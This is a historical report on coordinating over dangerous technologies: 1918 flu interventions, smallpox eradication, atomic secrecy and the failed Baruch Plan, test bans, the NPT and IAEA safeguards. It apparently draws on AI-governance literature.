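
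A more serious difficulty is that the virus spread from east to west, so western cities had longer to prepare. Cincinnati's mayor and Omaha's health commissioner both said they were acting on the experience of eastern cities. Cities had learned from each other's fires in the same way. Such learning probably saved lives, but it also spoils the comparison. The virus may have weakened by the time it reached the west, and people there may have started avoiding crowds before anyone ordered them to.

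Economists who have tried to correct for this disagree about the result. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) allowed for each city's longitude and the date the virus arrived, and still found total deaths 24 to 34 per cent lower in cities that were both quick and strict, with no extra damage to business. In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Barro (2020) was concerned that high deaths might themselves lead a city to keep its schools shut for longer. He therefore used distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began, to predict how long each city would keep its measures. Cities predicted to keep them longer had clearly flatter peaks in deaths. Total deaths fell by around 8 per cent for about 47 more days of measures (counting two measures on one day as two), which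 is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. If the virus was weakening as it moved, however, distance from Boston could have affected deaths directly, which would bias these estimates.

The records are also in dispute. Barry (2007), in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, argued that New York never imposed the quarantine that Markel's team credited it with. Their evidence all traced back to statements by the city's health commissioner, a political appointee. The health department's own reports did not mention a quarantine, though they were detailed enough to count the laboratory flasks washed. Chicago closed its theatres three weeks after the date the study used. Markel's team stood by the press reports. These are only two of the 43 cities, but the doubts about them matter more because New York was the earliest to act in the study and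 Chicago was joint third.

The best evidence may come from comparing each city with itself over time. Many cities had two peaks, and Markel's team found none whose second peak came while its first measures were still in force. Deaths typically rose again after officials lifted the measures. This comparison avoids the differences between eastern and western cities, but officials lifted measures when deaths were falling, and people probably relaxed their own precautions at the same time. The measures probably lowered the peak. Their effect on total deaths was smaller, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to about a third.

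### From mass vaccination to finding cases

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected and scarred or blinded many of the rest. Vaccination against it dates from 1796, and by the 1950s Europe and North America were largely free of the disease. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization (WHO) that its members eradicate smallpox everywhere. They agreed the next year but gave the effort little money. Nobody knew how much smallpox there was. Countries reported 77,555 cases in 1959, which may have been as few as 1 in 100 actual cases, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute.

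In 1966 the WHO's members voted special funds for an Intensified Programme to end smallpox within ten years. When it began on 1 January 1967, the disease was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year in 44 countries. The American doctor D. A. Henderson ran the programme from a small unit in Geneva.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population. The reasoning depends on R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, an average case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) people. The disease dies out when this number is below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/R0. Estimates of R0 for smallpox vary, but if it is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent. A vaccine that works in 95 per cent of people would have to reach about 84 per cent of the population to meet that threshold.

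The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but they don't. A 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95 per cent of its 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Five per cent of 23 million is more than a million people, and if they live in the same villages, the disease can spread among them almost as if nobody were immune. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which compares smallpox with malaria, quotes a complaint that teams vaccinated schoolchildren repeatedly to get high scores. Those scores, like the Forest Service's count of acres burned, measured the wrong thing.

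William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, showed that a different method could work better. Staff looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, an approach known as ring vaccination. Leicester, in England, had relied on prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine since 1877. The review article *Smallpox* describes how the later campaign worked:

1. Searchers went from village to village, followed up rumours and identified anyone who might have smallpox.
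2. The programme isolated the patient at or near home, supplied food and hired a guard to watch day and night until the scabs had fallen off.
3. Vaccinators traced everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and vaccinated them, the neighbours and the residents of villages within 5 kilometres. They checked houses against a map and a census.
4. Staff telephoned or telegraphed the places where the patient had probably caught the disease, and the places the patient had since visited, so that teams there could do the same.

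This could work even where far fewer than 80 per cent of people were immune. In a district where half the people are immune and R0 is 5, each case infects 2.5 others and the outbreak grows. If teams find patients soon enough to prevent 70 per cent of those infections, each case infects 0.75 others. A hundred cases then lead to 75, then 56, and after ten rounds about six. Isolation and well-placed vaccine make up for the lower general immunity, though each case must still infect fewer than one other person on average.

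The method works only if a disease develops slowly enough for health workers to find and vaccinate contacts in time. Smallpox took about twelve days to produce symptoms, people seldom passed it on before they were visibly ill, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure could still protect them. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues, 2004) supports this with a mathematical model in which vaccinating direct contacts can contain an outbreak if doctors diagnose cases quickly, though even a successful effort may take a long time.

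### The last cases and the cost

Better tools helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a two-pronged needle held just enough vaccine for one person and took minutes to learn to use. At one point, 150,000 field workers were searching for cases in the Indian subcontinent. Recorded cases rose sharply at first because they found outbreaks that nobody had reported.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The eradication programme had missed its target by ten months. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a laboratory studying the virus. She died in September. How the virus reached her remains disputed. The WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, and laboratories gave up their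 stocks until only two, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus.

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors paid $98 million in total, and the countries where the disease was still spreading paid about $200 million. Before eradication, the world was spending an estimated $1 billion a year on vaccination, quarantine and treating vaccine complications. Rich countries could stop vaccinating only when smallpox was gone from poor ones, which gave them a selfish reason to contribute.

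### Why smallpox was easier than most

Smallpox had several features that few other diseases share:

- It infected only humans, so no animal could reintroduce it.
- Almost everyone who caught it had a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture.
- Survivors were immune for life, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years.
- Both the disease and the vaccine left scars, so an inspector could check what local officials claimed.

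Malaria lacks nearly all of these features. Mosquitoes carry it, people can have it without obvious symptoms, and they can catch it again. The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with more money and political support than the smallpox campaign had, and abandoned the goal in 1969. The WHO succeeded against smallpox in many of the same countries, so competent management cannot be the whole explanation for that success.

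Force played some part in eradicating smallpox. Guards kept patients indoors, and in India and Bangladesh in the 1970s some teams broke into houses and vaccinated people who were struggling to get away. This may have stopped some outbreaks in the last months, but it also gave families a reason to hide the sick, when the campaign depended on people reporting cases and offered cash rewards for doing so. In Brazil and West Africa, teams had mostly been able to vaccinate people who gathered for vaccination. Compulsion had a poor record in England too, where fining and jailing parents who refused infant vaccination led to mass protests, and in 1898 Parliament let parents opt out on grounds of conscience. Coercion probably sped up eradication in South Asia, but there is little evidence that eradication required it.

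Cold War cooperation mattered more, particularly at the start. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States was the largest donor overall. Without the vaccine and money, many poor countries would have taken much longer to eliminate smallpox. But the field workers were mostly local, and their governments paid two-thirds of the cost. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues), the standard account, was written largely by people who ran the programme. Historians have criticised it for concentrating on the years after 1967 and giving too little attention to earlier national efforts.

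The superpowers could cooperate against smallpox because neither had to give up an advantage over the other. Both could gain goodwill in newly independent countries, and both could stop vaccinating at home. But neither government agreed to destroy its last stocks of the virus, and the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

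## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949: secrecy and the failed plan for international control

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in the core of an atom, could split a uranium nucleus. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and after eighty doublings it matches the number of atoms in about half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, those eighty doublings take roughly a millionth of a second.

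The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that would sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he feared a German bomb and tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their results.

### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

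A bad cold delayed Leo Szilard, and by the time he recovered, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California had all seen that fission might cause a chain reaction. They did so independently and within about a week of each other, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Fermi reluctantly agreed to secrecy, but Joliot-Curie's group did not, and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. Their second paper showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a nuclear project straight afterwards.

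According to Ord, Joliot-Curie refused because he wanted to publish a discovery his team had worked hard for. The French group also replied that the request had come too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, opposed secrecy on principle, since he thought open science could rise above national disputes. The research teams faced much the same incentives as the two states in the arms race described earlier. A team that kept quiet while a rival published would lose the credit without keeping the discovery secret, and in 1939 nobody could punish the rival.

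Szilárd had more success in 1940, when he had fewer people to persuade. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Fermi found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilárd talked him out of publishing the result. German physicists also measured graphite, perhaps with impure samples, and wrongly rejected it. They relied instead on heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen), which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The German project never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

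Publishing Fermi's result might have corrected the German mistake, but the Germans might also not have read it. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Emigration had also weakened the German project. About half of the country's nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 had left, many of them to escape the Nazis. Keeping Fermi's result secret probably did some good, but there is little reason to think that it decided the race.

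Also in 1940, the physicist Louis Turner asked Szilárd whether to publish an idea he had for making what is now called plutonium, a second material for bombs. Szilárd asked him to wait, and he did. Another American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other physicists protested. The United States then began to hold back nuclear papers systematically. But Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed why.

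Szilárd has since become an example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time to reduce the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to check that story, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced her findings. She concluded that his success was limited or ambiguous. He got physicists to withhold several sensitive results and probably slowed the German project a little, but it fell behind for other reasons. Ord similarly finds that the secret patent had almost no effect on events.

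### Spies and leaks

Szilárd also helped start the American bomb programme. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt by letter that a bomb might be possible. An underfunded committee then made slow progress for three years. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. He hid its main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and tried to make sure scientists knew only what their work required.

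Soviet intelligence got most of what it needed anyway. Ord's account of the spying includes these leaks:

- In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's MAUD report, which explained how to build a uranium bomb. Soviet officials had it about as early as American scientists did.
- By March 1943 Soviet scientists had learned, probably from the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium.
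- In 1944 and 1945 Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass described the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

The spies passed on 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate, and historians often credit them with saving the Soviet programme one or two years. Recruiters appealed more to the good of the world than to money, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time. Ord concedes that the number of communist sympathisers in universities and government offices may have been unusually high, but he still expects spying to work well against other important technologies.

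Officials leaked information by accident too. In August 1945 Groves released the Smyth Report, a public account of the project meant to mark the limit of what scientists could discuss. The first edition mentioned that by-products could "poison" a reactor and stop it working, and Groves had the sentence removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and found the missing sentence.

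The most useful secret was that a bomb could be built. Governments that doubted this had a reason to hold back, because they could spend a fortune and end up with nothing. The attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 removed that doubt, and Stalin immediately expanded the Soviet programme.

Groves kept the project's secrets much better from his own side. In January 1946 American military planners drew up a war plan calling for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

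### Bohr, the Franck Report and the petition

In 1944 Bohr tried to get governments to think about an arms race before one began. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control. His July memorandum for Roosevelt did not explain how such control would work. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

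Historians disagree about Roosevelt's reaction to Bohr. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr left the meeting with a false impression, and that he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. The documents support Zaidi and Dafoe's account. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing not to tell the world about the bomb, and to investigate Bohr's activities.

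In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, sent the government the Franck Report. They predicted that the United States would lose its lead within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an international agreement would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. A government panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered demonstrations and reluctantly decided that none was likely to make Japan surrender.

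On 17 July Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition to the new president, Harry Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed terms of surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached him. The bombs killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of the year, and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki.

The scientists were right about the arms race, but they had almost no power. Roosevelt had restricted nuclear policy to a small committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush had told the scientists working on the bomb not to discuss policy. Voters had no part in the decision because they did not know the project existed.

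### Civilian control in the United States

The public could join the argument after Hiroshima. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to build one soon anyway.

The first dispute was over whether the military or civilians would run nuclear work in the United States. The May–Johnson Bill, introduced in Congress in October 1945 with military backing, would have given the armed forces a large role. Younger scientists from the project organised against it, and about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby politicians and talk to reporters. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring strengthened support for military control, and Truman wavered.

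The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave the government's reactors, bomb plants and nuclear materials to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This was a victory for public campaigning, but the president appointed the commissioners, and the Act made information about nuclear weapons secret unless officials chose to release it. Seven years later, with civilian control in place, Robert Dahl complained that democracy did not work for atomic policy.

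The campaign also took up scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into the domestic bill than into examining their government's plans for international control.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the United Nations (UN) set up an Atomic Energy Commission, the UNAEC, to plan how countries could jointly control the technology. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics and drafted much of their report, which they finished in March.

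They started from the view that a ban with inspectors would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. The committee proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether:

1. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also do its own weapons research, so that it would know what to look for.
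2. The Authority would spread its plants among countries. If the agreement collapsed, no single state would be left with all of them.
3. Governments could run power stations and laboratories under licence, using fuel from the Authority that had been "denatured", or altered so that it would not explode.
4. The United States would hand over its information, its plants and finally its bombs in stages.

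This made cheating much easier to recognise. Suppose twenty states run enrichment plants legally and one of them is secretly making bombs. An inspector who finds a plant learns very little, since nineteen of the twenty states are doing nothing wrong. If no state may own such a plant, finding one proves a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Other governments would then have some time to respond before the cheating state had a bomb.

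The plan had weak points. Denaturing was speculative, and the committee admitted that a skilled team could reverse it. Other scientists criticised the report for relying on denaturing, which never worked as hoped. The committee did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the UN would destroy or keep the existing ones, and it said little about punishing violations. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, the whole plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

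### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UNAEC that its members had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

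| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | States keep them |
| Early steps | Staged exchange of information and facilities | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over last | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within the three months |
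| Punishment | Left mostly open | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violations under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The veto allowed any of five great powers, including the Soviet Union, to block action by the UN Security Council. Baruch feared that a state could break the treaty and then veto its own punishment. Critics such as Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power began building bombs in violation of the treaty, the others could threaten war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that it was essential to prevent states from vetoing their punishment, which made it hard for him to give way.

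In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the vote had no practical effect. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 commentary, the bargaining continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

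### Why the plan failed

One way to test each explanation is to ask whether the two governments would have reached a deal if that one problem had been solved.

The order of the steps was a serious problem. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing a deal into small steps, so that neither side gains much by walking out. That works less well with secrets, because a country can't take back the location of a hidden plant once inspectors have reported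 it.

A fairer timetable would still have required foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, which Stalin opposed for both practical and political reasons. This disagreement was deeper than the one about the veto. A list of Soviet nuclear sites would have helped anyone planning to bomb them, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, so a Soviet adviser expected any international authority to be American in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States without the Soviet government seeing them as a threat to its survival.

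Secrecy made the American government overconfident. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945 Groves usually said it would take twenty. People who doubted him could not see the information he was using, and Truman accepted his view. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to make concessions. But better information might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe think solid evidence of Soviet progress might have led to an American attack instead of an agreement.

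Baruch was the wrong choice of negotiator. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and soon regretted it. Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise because he thought the United States would stay ahead for decades. A more flexible negotiator might have offered better terms, but by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

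Stalin's own bomb programme comes closest to explaining the plan's failure on its own. Historians think that after August 1945 he was fully committed to the programme and unlikely to accept any form of international control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. That is one man's recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that there is little historical work on the Soviet side. Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs, so each government had reason to expect the other to refuse.

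Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They also warn against drawing much from a single case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. For example, one historian has suggested that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more willing to accommodate the United States.

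They recommend studying the decisions made along the way, which provide more evidence than the final result. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, came to support international control in late 1945 after he found that having the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind several times within a year about what to ask of the Soviet Union in return for cooperation. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and formally offered to give it up, which few people would have predicted. But much of the support for that offer came from officials who would abandon it as soon as it seemed to require a major sacrifice.

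The failure in 1946 is weaker evidence about what might have happened two years earlier, when Bohr wanted to approach Stalin. The Soviet programme was still small then, and nobody had used the bomb. Ord argues that telling Stalin would have done little harm, since his spies were already giving him the secrets. It might have removed one cause of distrust, but international control would still have required Stalin to let inspectors in, and nothing suggests that he was more willing to do so in 1944.

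## Nuclear weapons, 1949 to 1991: test bans, inspections and near misses

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by 1960 Britain and France had tested theirs. No government now expected an international authority to own the world's nuclear plants. Negotiators turned to narrower matters, such as where a state could test its bombs, which states could have them, and which missiles could carry them.

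### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

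Fallout also gave people far from the test sites a personal reason to object. One of its ingredients, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls with the rain onto grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and the strontium settles in their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth for testing, and eventually collected about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published its first results in November 1961, reporting that strontium-90 had been rising in children born in the early 1950s.

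The survey probably contributed to the treaty, mainly by involving thousands of families in measuring a danger they couldn't see. Popular accounts often credit a more dramatic finding, that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. That finding came after the treaty, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their baby teeth until about 1969.

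Public pressure had already led the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, with no treaty and no inspections. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

Underground tests were the main obstacle to a treaty. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle and that the two sides were arguing over whether to have seven or three. That summer they avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. More than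 90 governments had signed by 12 September, when Kennedy was urging the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The ban reduced the harm from testing without slowing the arms race much. Fallout declined quickly, although France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but the later ones were all underground. Public interest faded as the fallout declined.

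### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. In return, they kept the right to nuclear power, with help from countries that already had it, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

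The promise to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no timetable or penalty, and many governments have complained about that ever since. Any member can leave with three months' notice. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

The treaty still benefited a country without a bomb, because it restrained that country's neighbours. Many governments had little wish for nuclear weapons if no one else in their region had them, but did not want to be the only state without them. As in the easier version of the arms race described earlier, such states mainly need to know what the others are doing, which they can learn from inspections.

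The promise of help with nuclear power had its own risks. The United States had been supplying reactors and training abroad since 1953 under its Atoms for Peace programme. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts that the programme probably sped up the spread of weapons, but notes that it also led to many of the controls that now limit them. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

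### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its methods, known as safeguards, resemble a financial audit:

1. Declaration: the state lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Material accounting: plant operators measure and record what arrives, what leaves and what they have in stock. The state sends these figures to the IAEA.
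3. Seals and cameras: inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can move material between visits without leaving a trace.
4. Inspection: inspectors compare the records with the stock, count items, take samples and check the seals.

Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235 (the kind that splits most readily), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further.

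Power stations are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count. A typical reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. One assembly, a bundle of rods about four metres long, might hold 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, or about 18 kg of uranium-235. Someone would have to steal at least five assemblies to get a significant quantity.

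A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is harder to check, because much of the material is dissolved in liquid. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg. It should have 50 kg left, but inspectors measure 47 kg. Someone may have taken 3 kg, or the measurements may be wrong. The figure for what arrived could be off by 1 per cent, or 5 kg, which is more than the missing amount. In a plant ten times the size, the same error would be 50 kg, more than six significant quantities. Seals and cameras matter most in such plants, because inspectors cannot rule out theft from the accounts alone.

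The 3 kg also looks more serious if the official quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, which would make a significant quantity of plutonium 1 kg.

The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear states to accept inspections. They have volunteered some of their plants for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections only for particular items, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes.

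### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found all the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on a secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used large electromagnets. The United States had used the same method for the Hiroshima bomb and later described it publicly. Some of Iraq's work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter.

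After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. Inspectors also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a rushed plan to build a bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its declared reactors, hoping to remove the uranium between inspections.

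The accounts of declared material were accurate, but they didn't cover material Iraq hadn't declared. The IAEA had the right to ask for special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to look for secret plants. In 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that states can choose whether to accept. It lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs to find traces of undeclared work.

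### Why so few states built the bomb

At the same March 1963 news conference, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether you count India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. Vermeer finds that dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have ever had their own.

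Kennedy's remark was a warning about what might happen without a test ban, though writers often present it as a prediction that turned out wrong. He was arguing for a ban, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound large. He got a partial ban five months later, so his warning was never really tested.

Four countries show how different the reasons for stopping could be.

| | How far it got | Main reasons it stopped | Joined the NPT |
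|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Years of weapons research | Cost, opposition at home, expected American help | 1970 |
| South Korea | Early weapons work; tried to buy a plutonium plant | American threats to loans and the alliance | 1975 |
| Taiwan | A research reactor and plutonium experiments | American pressure in the 1970s and in 1988 | 1970 |
| South Africa | Six bombs | Less threat from abroad; end of isolation | 1991 |

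Sweden had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, and in the 1950s many of its military leaders wanted one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's organisation leading the opposition, and parliament put off a decision. The armed forces realised that a bomb would use up money they needed for aircraft and other weapons. Many officials also thought the United States would probably defend Sweden, even though Sweden was officially neutral. Sweden had largely given up the idea by the time it signed the NPT in 1968, and the treaty made that decision formal and harder to reverse.

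American pressure mattered much more in South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea's leader, Park Chung-hee, began looking into nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. American officials warned him that he could lose loans and military support, and in 1976 he abandoned a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The threat worked because South Korea depended on American troops. Taiwan had already joined the NPT when American officials made it stop secret nuclear work in the 1970s. It later resumed the work, and in 1988 a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. The Americans then had the reactor used for the work shut down. Pressure was more effective in both cases because the United States also protected the country, and protection alone would have been less effective too.

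South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. Its white minority government built them while Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola and most of the world was shunning South Africa over apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled in 1989, when the Cubans were leaving, the Soviet threat was fading and he wanted better relations abroad. Critics have suggested he also didn't want to leave them to a future black majority government. South Africa revealed the programme only in 1993, and the IAEA checked its production records.

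Lack of interest probably explains more cases than any of these, because most countries had no enemy that would have made a bomb worth the expense. It is also the hardest explanation to test, since a government that never considered building a bomb leaves few records on the question. The treaty may still have kept interest low by assuring countries that their neighbours had no nuclear weapons. American pressure was strong but selective. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons, and for most of the 1980s it gave aid to Pakistan, which was building a bomb, because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

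### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

The number of weapons in the two largest arsenals kept rising. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, a proposal that became known as the freeze. Up to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982. That November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that put it on the ballot. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a freeze, but the Senate rejected it. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

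The movement failed to get a freeze, but historians disagree about whether it changed Reagan's policy. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of anti-nuclear campaigns, argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiations he had not wanted. Reagan's supporters say his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. Other historians credit Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, which long predated the marches, or the reforming Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

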